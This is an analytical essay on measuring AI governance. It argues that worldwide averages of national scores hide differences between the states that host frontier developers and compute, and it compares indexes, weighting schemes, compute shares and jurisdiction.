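# Uneven AI regulation across countries and the limits of a global governance score

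## Governance scores, scenario axes and the states that lead in AI

AI governance is the laws, institutions and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. It varies widely between countries. Some have passed laws with fines, others publish voluntary guidance, and many have neither. Writers who compare countries, or who imagine how AI might develop over the next decade, often reduce this variety to a global score, which is a single value for the whole world, such as a number out of 100 or a setting of "strong" or "weak".

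The usual objection to global scores is that developers in the United States and China train most of the world's most capable models, so other countries' rules affect how those models are made only indirectly, if at all. An average over all countries can therefore rise while American and Chinese rules stay weak, or fall while those rules become strict. Whether this makes a global score useless or only incomplete depends on how far a country's rules have effect beyond its borders and on the kind of risk in question.

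### Frontier AI and the states that host it

A general-purpose AI model can do many different jobs, such as translating a contract, writing software and answering medical questions. Frontier AI refers to the most capable of these models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for an international summit in 2023, applied the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because better ones have appeared.

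As the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a law that treats frontier models differently from other systems has to define them first. California defines them as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used that threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both release general-purpose models, but their estimated training computation falls below it. The weakness of a fixed threshold is that developers well behind the leaders will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

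Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training of its V3 model, a figure cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). That is about what a thousand chips would deliver running day and night for nearly four months. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip with half that capacity counts as half a unit.

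A host state is one with legal power over frontier developers or over the compute they use. A country would qualify even if its only connection to frontier AI were a large data centre that an American company rents for training. A leading state is a host state whose own developers are at or near the frontier, which at present means the United States and China. Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Even so, the assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite put leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026.

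Where a model is trained matters because, as Schwab and colleagues explain, training determines what the model can do, and every product built on it inherits those abilities. A government with no frontier developer in its country can still regulate the hospital that buys a model or the platform that offers it to the public, but it has no direct legal authority over the developer when the developer decides what the model will be able to do.

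### Four parts of governance strength

Governance strength is how far a state's binding rules and their enforcement constrain AI developers. A state that can block a model's release after a failed safety test has stronger governance than one that asks developers to publish a safety policy. A state that funds an AI institute and publishes ethical principles may still have almost no governance strength.

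The idea has four parts: whether a rule is binding, whether it covers frontier developers, what it requires of them, and whether anyone enforces it. A rule that is strong on one part is weak on another more often than one might expect.

Singapore's AI governance frameworks give companies detailed guidance on internal oversight and human involvement, and a companion tool lets them test their claims, but neither creates penalties. Because a provision can be detailed without being legally binding, Prabhakar and colleagues score detail and legal status separately. Provisions in binding law are a minority elsewhere too, making up only 22% of those that Schwab and colleagues mapped across twenty jurisdictions.

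A binding rule may also apply to someone other than the model's developer. India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries require platforms to report certain offences to the authorities, and a platform that fails to act loses its legal protection for what users post. The rules place no duty on the company that trained the model. South Korea's AI statute does cover model developers, in part through a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The comparison here depends on whom a law covers, and a law can cover frontier developers without using the word "frontier".

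Duties also differ in content. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 127 prohibitions and counted 90 that ban a use of AI, 24 that ban a capability and 13 that ban an outcome. These differ largely in when a regulator can act. A regulator can test a model for a forbidden capability before release, but can punish a forbidden use only after someone has misused the model. Two states could both have "binding rules on frontier AI" even if one requires a document and the other requires proof that a model cannot do a particular dangerous thing.

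Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act is the clearest case of a law without coercion behind it. The government can request information, issue guidance and disclose who has failed to comply, but the Act contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Even where penalties exist, an authority has to learn of a breach before it can act. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the prohibitions they recorded do not specify who would detect a violation. Of the remainder, only 14% identify a monitor other than the regulated party. Reading the statutes also cannot show how often regulators open cases or make a company change a model, and Prabhakar and colleagues state explicitly that their framework does not estimate enforcement success.

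Adding up the four parts would be misleading. Suppose a state scores 100 for binding force, 100 for coverage, 100 for the content of its duties and 0 for enforcement. Its ordinary average is 75, which would suggest strong governance, but its geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) is 0. The geometric mean is probably closer to the truth for rules of this kind, although a score of 0 is too harsh, since companies sometimes obey unenforced laws out of caution or concern for their reputation.

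### How a score for the whole world arises

The arithmetic above illustrates a general problem with composite indices, which combine many indicators into one number using weights that their makers choose. Adding weighted indicators lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), uses an eight-indicator index of technological achievement as its worked example. Finland scores 74 overall and Japan 70, but Finland scores 19 on patents to Japan's 100, and 100 on university enrolment in science and engineering to Japan's 36. The handbook calls the weights "essentially value judgements", which also applies to the choice to weight indicators equally.

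A national AI policy score is often already an average of unlike things, only some of which constrain developers, before anyone averages across countries. The framework of Prabhakar and colleagues rates a country from 1 to 5 in five categories, each worth 20% by default. One category covers risk governance and safety, and another covers socioeconomic impact and innovation. A country with 1 for safety and 4 for everything else would get a respectable 3.4 overall, partly because of policies that promote AI. Prabhakar and colleagues know this and want the category results reported alongside the total.

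One of the two ways to produce a global score is to average national scores. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average of roughly 35 out of 100 across 135 countries, with the United States at 53.34 and China at 43.58. In a simple average, each country has 1/135 of the weight, so if both of these leading AI states rose to 100 and nothing else changed, the global score would rise by about 0.8 points. Such a small change is not a defect in an index of human rights and responsible use in every country it covers, but it would be a serious one in a measure of how tightly the world controls frontier developers.

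The other way uses imagined scenarios instead of national data. When planners cannot predict how a technology will develop, they write short accounts of several different futures and test a policy against them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the practice to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and dangerous contingency without first agreeing on its probability. To keep the futures distinct, planners pick a few scenario axes, which are uncertain factors with two or more settings. For example, combining AI progress (slow or fast) with governance (weak or strong) gives four futures to describe.

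The OECD (2024) used such a two-by-two grid. One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access. The OECD treated "the global governance system" as one actor that gives each of these aims more or less priority. The scenarios range from the best, in which the system achieves both aims, to the worst, in which it achieves neither. No cell describes a world in which one large power puts safety first and another does not.

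In a more elaborate example, the British government's science advisers built the first edition of their scenarios, in 2023, from five axes with two extremes each, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six axes, each running from 1 to 5. One axis, "global cooperation", runs from rivalry that leads to fragmentation and conflict (1) to a world where nations still compete but agree on shared standards for AI governance (5). Each scenario gets one value on this axis for the entire world.

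Cooperation differs somewhat from governance strength, since two states could each regulate strictly and agree on nothing. But both are reduced to a single axis for the same reason. Every additional two-way axis doubles the number of combinations, and a set of scenarios too large to keep in mind is of little use to a policymaker. The written scenarios restore some of the missing detail. In the "Take-Off" scenario, the United States controls the most advanced systems, China is close behind, and the arms race between them pushes safety aside. The chart of axis values gives this scenario a low mark for cooperation, which doesn't show which government, if either, had tried to restrain its developers.

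### Two countries with one average

In a hypothetical world of two countries, one scores 80 out of 100 for governance strength and the other scores 20. The average is 50 regardless of which country has the higher score.

Now suppose that developers in country A train 95% of frontier models. Strict domestic rules apply to 95% of those models if A scores 80 and B scores 20, but to only 5% if the scores are reversed. The average is 50 in both cases. Changes in the average are not very informative either. If A starts at 20 and B at 80, and B tightens its rules until it scores 100, the average rises from 50 to 60, but the domestic rules for 95% of frontier development stay the same.

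We can't tell from the arithmetic how different the two worlds really are. If B has most of the world's paying customers and bars any model that fails its tests, A's developers may end up following B's rules whatever A's legislature does. And if one badly controlled model can cause harm everywhere, one model in twenty may be enough to do so, and the world where A scores 80 is less safe than that number suggests.

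People who accept the example draw different conclusions from it. Some would keep a worldwide score, which is 50 in both cases, as a summary of how far protection has spread. Others would report each host state separately, so that "A 80, B 20" and "A 20, B 80" stay distinct. A third group would take the lowest score among the leading states, because they think the least careful leader determines how much danger everyone faces. If both countries are near the frontier, the result is 20 in both cases. If B is too far behind to count as a leader, the result is A's score, which is 80 in the first case and 20 in the second.

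The choice between these positions depends partly on facts about law. One is how much the leading states' rules for frontier developers differ. If those states scored 50 and 48, for example, a single number would lose very little. It also matters what happens to developers when one leading state regulates and its rival does not, since they might comply, move abroad or lose ground to competitors. Finally, the more one state's rules bind developers in another, the weaker the case for separate national scores.

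The remaining disagreement is about how harm accumulates. Fraud with cloned voices plausibly grows with the number of developers who take no precautions, so each additional state that regulates well reduces it somewhat, and an average governance score tracks this risk reasonably well. An average is less suited to the risk from a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because a single developer under a single lax government might be enough to cause the harm.

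## The case for a single worldwide score

People who favour a worldwide score point out that AI is used nearly everywhere. The Global Center on AI Governance estimates that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools, and it found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries it studied. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm needs an official who must explain the decision and a court that can reverse it. American and Chinese rules for model developers provide neither, so a score limited to those two countries would miss the protection that person needs most.

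The argument is also about who gets a say. Rachel Adams, chief executive of the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, writes in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) that the future of AI cannot be left to "those with the greatest technological power". The center argues that AI can worsen disinformation, surveillance and cybercrime more in African countries than elsewhere because of weak institutions and local inequality. If that is right, the countries with the least influence over frontier developers may most need good rules of their own.

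### Protection in the countries where people use AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by the Global Center on AI Governance, is a large-scale attempt to measure this kind of protection. For the second edition, published in July 2026, the center hired one local expert in each country. These experts gathered more than 68,000 data points on the period from November 2023 to September 2025. The indicators turn UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles into things a researcher can check. They cover government policy, the work of civil society and the wider conditions for both, on subjects ranging from AI in public services to labour rights and safety.

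The breakdown is more useful than the overall average of about 35. Countries in the Global North (broadly, the richer industrialised countries) average 55, and those in the Global South average 27. Norway has the highest score, 74.66. In the Global South, 78% of the policy frameworks the researchers recorded are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The researchers found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active frameworks worldwide. A development agency could act on figures like these, for example by paying to train regulators in a country that has passed a law but not implemented it.

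A worldwide survey can also show whether the gap between the Global South and the Global North is closing, which a study of only the United States and China could not. Since the first edition, the average number of index topics that a country's frameworks cover has risen 88% in the Global South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and 35% in the Global North, from 8.2 to 11.1. The South is catching up in percentage terms, but the gap has grown from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

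The index has a safety dimension, but none of the indicators the center describes when presenting its results singles out frontier developers. They cover matters such as whether a government discloses its own algorithms, whether policy protects children and whether workers have rights when AI changes their jobs. The Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.64 and Nigeria 45.93, both ahead of China, while the United States is well behind Chile at 61.91. That order is at least plausible as a ranking of commitments to human rights in the use of AI, but it would be very hard to defend as a ranking of control over frontier models.

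### A single axis for a small set of scenarios

Scenario writers have a more practical reason to treat the world as one unit. The OECD's 2024 grid of safety against access was material for a day-and-a-half meeting of its Global Strategy Group, which the OECD (2024) describes as informal and interactive. The first part included governments from inside and outside the OECD, business representatives and trade unions. According to the OECD (2025), an expert group had already worked through more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities, and its scenarios were a key input to the discussion.

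If the organisers had given the United States and China separate settings for safety, the group would have had eight scenarios to discuss instead of four. Separate settings on both axes would have produced sixteen. The group could have discarded some as implausible, but choosing which ones would have taken time and invited arguments among delegates.

The two axes, safeguards and access to AI, also present every government with a dilemma. One of the two mixed scenarios has careful safeguards but narrow access, and the other has wide access but weak safeguards. Even a country with no frontier developer has a stake in that choice and can influence it through international standards and agreements.

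The OECD also included rivalry between states, making "managing evolving global power dynamics" part of a discussion theme in all four scenarios. This partly answers the objection that a world-level axis leaves out the great powers, but a theme common to every scenario does not distinguish one from another. A policy that works only if American and Chinese rules tighten together could therefore look sound in both high-safety scenarios. How much this matters depends largely on whether the two countries' rules tend to move together.

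### How four indexes rank the United States and China

A worldwide average also depends on the national scores that go into it, and the main indexes disagree about the two leading states.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators and ranked China first and the United States second. A year later, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai also scored 40 countries, in *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (Global AI Governance Index, 2026), but ranked the United States first with 77.5 and China second with 71.4.

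The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research organisation, groups countries into tiers in its index of alignment with democratic values. The index began in 2021 with 30 countries and 12 metrics, according to the organisation's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). The 2026 edition rates 90 countries. Rotenberg, the organisation's founder, reports that it downgraded the United States to the third of five tiers and placed China in the fourth, alongside Russia and India.

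| Index | Reported by | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2025 | Zeng and colleagues | 40 | 2nd | 1st |
| Global AI Governance Index 2026 | Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | 40 | 77.5 (1st) | 71.4 (2nd) |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance | 135 | 53.34 | 43.58 |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy index 2026 | Rotenberg | 90 | Tier III of V | Tier IV of V |

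The groups disagree mostly because they define good governance differently. China will lose points on an index of democratic values whatever duties Beijing places on AI developers. The Fudan researchers give a quarter of their total to inclusiveness, which includes open-weight models (those anyone can download) and digital aid to poorer countries, and China comes first on that dimension. They acknowledge that their framework closely matches the ideas about AI governance that China promotes. The American choice of democratic values is no more neutral, though perhaps more familiar to Western readers.

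The world averages are also hard to compare. The Global Index on Responsible AI averages about 35 and the Fudan index 39.3, while AFD (2026), the French development agency, reports a world average of 53 for "AI readiness". All three figures date from the same year. A scenario writer who wants a starting value for "global AI governance" could pick any of them, but each measures something different.

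### How China overtook the United States in the AGILE Index

In the previous edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the United States 72.3, ahead of China at 68.5. President Trump then repealed Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a trend toward more lenient AI legislation, citing the repeal as their example, and credit China with more consistent policies.

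Under the scoring rules, a country gets 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for a published draft and 0 for neither. An executive order can count as law, so repealing the American order while new legislation is still in preparation would lower the country's score from 100 to 50.

However, the effect on the overall score is tiny. That indicator is one of three on legislation, legislation is one of seven dimensions of "governance instruments", and governance instruments are one of four equally weighted pillars. A loss of 50 points therefore lowers the overall score by 50 × 1/3 × 1/7 × 1/4, or about 0.6 points. Even a fall from 100 to 0 on all three legislation indicators would lower it by only 3.6 points, and the United States had led by 3.8, so the repeal cannot be the main reason for the change in ranking.

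Other changes must have contributed. Between the two editions, the researchers expanded the sample from 14 countries to 40, revised the indicators and used newer data. A country's score for patents, for example, depends partly on which other countries are in the sample. It is also unclear what mark the United States received, because the methods appendix still lists it as an example of a country that earns the full 100 for comprehensive legislation.

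The repeal is also worrying for anyone who cares about frontier AI, because it removed a major federal measure in the country with the most frontier developers. If it lowered the American score by 0.6 points, it lowered the average for 40 countries by only about 0.015.

Another weakness of Zeng and colleagues' index is that its indicator for comprehensive legislation excludes provincial and state laws, so California's statute on frontier models would not raise the United States' score on that indicator. Other rankings may give state laws more credit. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state lawmaking may explain why the country still ranks near the middle of an annual comparison of democratic and rights-based AI policy, even as the White House turns to deregulation.

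### Data centres, patents and compensability

Two of the four indexes also reward countries for having a large AI industry. The first pillar of the AGILE Index, which makes up a quarter of the total score, covers the level of AI development, including data centres, supercomputers, granted patents and private investment. The Fudan index gives the same weight to a "capability" dimension that includes data centres and clusters of AI chips. It counts patents under economic sustainability.

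Both teams give a reason for combining development and governance in one score. The Fudan researchers argue that talk of governance is feeble without technical capability behind it. This seems partly right, since a government with no skilled engineers would struggle to inspect a frontier model. Zeng and colleagues hold that "the level of governance should match the level of development". But averaging the two levels does not measure whether they match. A country that scores 90 for development and 30 for governance instruments has a serious problem by that principle, yet it averages 60, the same as a country that scores 60 for both.

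In the Fudan ranking, the United States leads China by 6.1 points overall, mostly because of its capability score of 95.9. China leads by 78.0 to 77.2 on responsibility, the dimension closest to governance in the ordinary sense, and by 75.1 to 60.4 on inclusiveness. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that China's capability score is slightly below its responsibility score, so without the capability dimension the American lead would be roughly two points at most, and might disappear. France, which ranks first for responsibility with 79.7, scores only 57.6 overall.

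The OECD's handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this offsetting of low scores by high ones compensability. The weights set how much a country must gain on one measure to offset a loss on another, whether or not anyone would accept that trade in practice.

The Fudan weights allow some odd trade-offs. The maturity of a government's AI governance is one of three indicators in one of the two halves of responsibility, so it carries 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/24 of the total. AI patents and renewable power capacity carry 1/36 each. A country whose governance maturity fell from 100 to 0 would lose about 4.2 points overall, and it could recover all of them by raising its scores for patents and renewable power by 75 points each.

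Index makers know these choices are contestable. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the methods paper for another national index, cites a review that found substantial criticism of weighting and aggregation, and found that researchers less often explore how robust the finished rankings are. Some methods, such as the geometric mean or comparing countries pair by pair on each indicator without adding anything up, limit compensation. Neither prevents compensation at the next stage, when gains in Norway can cancel losses in the United States in a worldwide average.

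Scaling also makes world trends hard to follow. The Fudan researchers convert each indicator with the formula 100 × (x − min)/(max − min), where x is the country's value and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the 40 countries. (They first take logarithms of very uneven data.) If every country doubled its AI patents, every patent score and the average would stay the same. The AGILE Index also scores such quantities relative to other countries, although its marks for having a law or a strategy can rise everywhere at once. The simple counts in the Global Index on Responsible AI, such as the number of topics a country's policies cover, are much better evidence of progress.

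### The index makers' reply

An index maker could reasonably answer that nobody proposed using the average in the way most of these complaints assume. All four groups publish results for individual countries, so a reader who wants only the United States and China can look them up. The Global Center on AI Governance also planned to release its country evidence as open data, which would let critics build their own index, including one that weights countries by the compute they host. AFD follows its world average of 53 with a warning about the "significant geographical fragmentation" behind it.

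The stated purposes of at least some of the indexes support this answer. The Global Center on AI Governance set out to measure progress towards AI that respects human rights, and to show governments and campaigners where laws or institutions are missing. Zeng and colleagues wanted to help countries recognise their stage of development and the gaps in their governance. Using either average to track frontier risk is the user's mistake rather than a flaw in the index.

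The reply is less convincing for the Fudan index. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance opens its report by saying that AI governance has become urgent because artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) may arrive and because resources are concentrated at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Yet none of the index's 37 indicators directly measures whether a government can stop one of those companies from releasing a dangerous model.

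## The case for scoring the states that host frontier developers and chips

To stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, a government needs legal power over the company, its staff or the computers it uses. Most governments have no such power over any frontier developer, however good their AI laws are. People who would score only the host states accept that AI rules in Norway or Chile protect Norwegians and Chileans. But they argue that countries without power over frontier development add nothing to a measure of how well the world controls it, and that these countries make up most of a worldwide average.

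### Which governments can inspect and compel

The argument starts from how few organisations decide to train the most capable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of "notable" models, which researchers select by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea 5. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95 on the list. These counts probably understate the concentration of frontier development, because "notable" is a broader category than "frontier" and includes a few university models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides the same database by estimated training computation instead of number of models, and attributes nearly all of that computation to the United States and China.

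The United States and China have power over the people who make decisions at frontier developers. If Congress or a state legislature passes the necessary law, an American court can order OpenAI to hand over its test results or hold back a model, and can punish executives who refuse. Chinese officials have comparable power over Alibaba, probably with fewer procedural limits.

Host states can also regulate many of the machines that AI developers use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the data centres that OpenAI rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, about as much as two large nuclear reactors supply. Demand that large is hard to hide from the authorities that approve power lines. The companies that run data centres could also help with enforcement. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025)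 describes a proposal for these operators to record how AI developers use their chips, check the developers' claims about that use and enforce regulations.

Brazil can do none of this at OpenAI's main sites. It can regulate how people in Brazil use a finished model, but it can't question an engineer in San Francisco who thinks the safety tests were rushed. A model that its developer uses only internally may never fall under Brazilian law.

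This reasoning proves less than some of its supporters want. Host states have powers that other states lack, but a government with a large market has some leverage too. A host state may also leave its legal powers unused. The United States, for example, could have complete authority over OpenAI and require nothing of the company. I think this second limitation favours scoring host states, though, because a score should record how they differ in using their powers.

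### Where AI chips end up

Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10% in China, rests largely on customs records. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (US holds over 70% of global AI compute) that the researchers relied on the fact that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the supply passes through Taiwan before going elsewhere. They then added the chips that China makes for itself.

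China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls. The American share of computing power is still growing, with the United States accounting for 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026.

Customs records are an imperfect guide because chips often cross borders inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's production of chips of all kinds. Yet official figures show chip imports of only $40 billion, or about 3% of world imports. An analyst who looked only at the customs category for chips would miss most of those that arrive inside servers, phones and cars.

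Two countries' records of the same trade can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute has been smuggled in two ways. The first adds up the chips alleged in indictments and press reports to have left legal supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers then adjusted this total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases. Their central guess was that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the trade. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells.

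The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

Even the top of that range would leave China far behind. The alleged 300,000 equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of roughly 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. Using the low and high ends of the interval instead gives about 7% and 14%. Since the middle figure is close to 10%, the customs method may already include many of the smuggled chips, although it covers a longer period. If so, adding them to the 10% would count them twice.

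A more recent claim suggests a figure in the upper half of the range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reached China. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so at the same ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million. This conversion is very rough because newer chips do more work per watt, and the claim may include chips that arrived in 2026.

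Surveys of individual sites give similar results. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters (groups of linked chips) in May 2025, and China had 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. By July 2026, only three Chinese sites were in the top 60 of a list of very large AI data centres in operation or under construction (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's best-known sites, has 7% of the estimated capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI.

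The American share is probably between 70% and 80% by any of these methods. The relative error is large for China, whose developers rank second, because its share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to the high teens.

### Weighting national scores by compute

These shares make it possible to calculate a compute-weighted average, in which each country counts in proportion to the AI compute it hosts. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives the United States 53.34 and China 43.58. Suppose that the countries hosting the other 18% of compute score 35 on average, like the world as a whole. The weighted average is then

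0.72 × 53.34 + 0.10 × 43.58 + 0.18 × 35 ≈ 49

compared with an unweighted average of about 35. The assumption about the other hosts is probably too pessimistic, because many of them are rich countries, and the index's average for the Global North is 55. Using 55 instead of 35 raises the result to about 53.

Weighting this index toward the host states raises the average, although critics of worldwide scores tend to expect weighting to reveal weakness that the simple average hides. Even if every other host scored zero, the weighted average would be about 43, above the simple average of 35, because both leading states score better than the typical country. A simple average can therefore be too high or too low, and readers can tell which only by looking at the leading states' own scores.

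The two averages differ more in how they respond to change. If the American score rose by ten points, the weighted average would rise by 7.2 points and the simple average by less than 0.1. A ten-point rise in China's score would add one point to the weighted average. The weighted average would suit anyone who mainly wants to track American policy, but it is then little more than the American score with some noise added.

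Weighting also distinguishes two cases that a simple average would score the same. Suppose again that one leading state scores 80 for governance strength and the other 20. If only the United States and China count, the Epoch AI shares of 72% and 10% become weights of about 88% and 12%. The weighted average is then 73 if the United States has the 80, and 27 if China has it. Allowing for smuggling by putting China's share at 14% instead of 10% changes these averages only slightly, to 70 and 30.

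But weighting can't fix an index that measures the wrong thing. The American score of 53.34 measures responsible use of AI, not control over frontier developers, and multiplying it by 0.72 doesn't change that. If Congress created a regulator that could block a model's release, the score might hardly change, and then neither would the weighted average.

An evaluator would first have to score each host state on its rules for frontier developers, and could then combine the results in a weighted average. Two of those scores would matter most, and it is hard to see what anyone gains by merging them. "United States 80, China 20" is about as short as "73", and a reader who knows the weights can calculate the combined score from the separate scores, but not the reverse.

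### Two world averages of democracy

Researchers who measure democracy have faced the same choice of weights for years. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates nearly every country in the world and publishes two global averages, one that counts every country equally and one that weights countries by population. V-Dem's 2025 report found that the country average had fallen to its 1996 level and the population-weighted average to its 1985 level. The decline looks worse when weighted by population partly because India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, has become much less democratic on V-Dem's measures.

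The right average depends on the question. Weighting countries equally describes the typical government, while weighting them by population describes how the typical person is governed. V-Dem publishes both averages, along with each country's score, so readers can choose.

AI indexes could adopt this practice. The simple average of 135 countries counts a state with a million people as much as India, so weighting by population would arguably be better for someone worried about unfair welfare algorithms. Compute is a more natural weight if the concern is frontier models.

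Compute is harder to assign to a country than population is. People mostly live in one country at a time, and a census can count them there, but a chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a developer from a third. A compute-weighted average therefore depends on which of these countries the scorer counts as the host.

### Four ways to be a host

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides national control over AI compute into three levels: how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. For frontier AI, a fourth level could be the country where the developer is incorporated.

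Identifying hosts by where the chips are located produces the longest list. Hawkins and colleagues studied nine public cloud providers, companies that rent out computing, with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which appears to report on the same research, counts 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training models. The list extends well beyond the United States and China, although counting regions doesn't measure their size and leaves out private clusters such as the ones xAI built in Memphis.

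Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales and company disclosures that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, about a fifth of what Google alone owns. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

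The table shows that the result for the 80/20 pair depends on the weights. The ownership row uses only the five big American companies, so it slightly understates the American weight. The last row uses Stanford HAI's counts of 50 and 30 notable models.

| Basis for the weights | US weight | China weight | Average if US 80, China 20 | Average if US 20, China 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
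| Location of compute added since 2022 | 88% | 12% | 73 | 27 |
| Ownership of compute, end of 2025 | 93% | 7% | 76 | 24 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Counting compute by who owns it instead of where it is located changes the averages by only three points. Counting notable models instead of compute changes them much more, because China releases many more notable models than its share of compute would suggest. Which row to use depends on whether one thinks danger comes from the number of capable developers (the last row) or the scale of computation (either of the two rows above it).

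### American operators in other countries

Richardson and colleagues explain that under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction, the legal authority to regulate, over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia may therefore be subject to both countries' laws.

Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States. They used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, although the data on China are particularly poor.

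If American companies also run about half of the 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China, the United States has some jurisdiction over roughly 80% of the world total. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because the data collection ended in 2024 and the researchers could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that political debate gets confused because governments use "sovereign" compute to mean either compute located in their country or compute that is both located and owned there. A country can host plenty of compute even if almost none of it is domestically owned.

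The tests can produce very different results for the same site, such as a campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan announced in 2025, G42, an Emirati company, would build a five-gigawatt site and operate it with several American companies. One part, Stargate UAE, would have one gigawatt. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of this part and OpenAI as the user, and very roughly estimates that it will have 2.5 million H100-equivalents when complete. That would be more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

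This compute would count as Emirati by location and as American by ownership and by the developer's home country. Both governments would have power over it, but of different kinds. Emirati officials could enter the building or cut off the electricity. They could not easily order OpenAI to change its safety tests in California, and if they closed the site, OpenAI could move the work to another data centre at some cost. A court in California would have jurisdiction over the people who decide what to train and when to release it.

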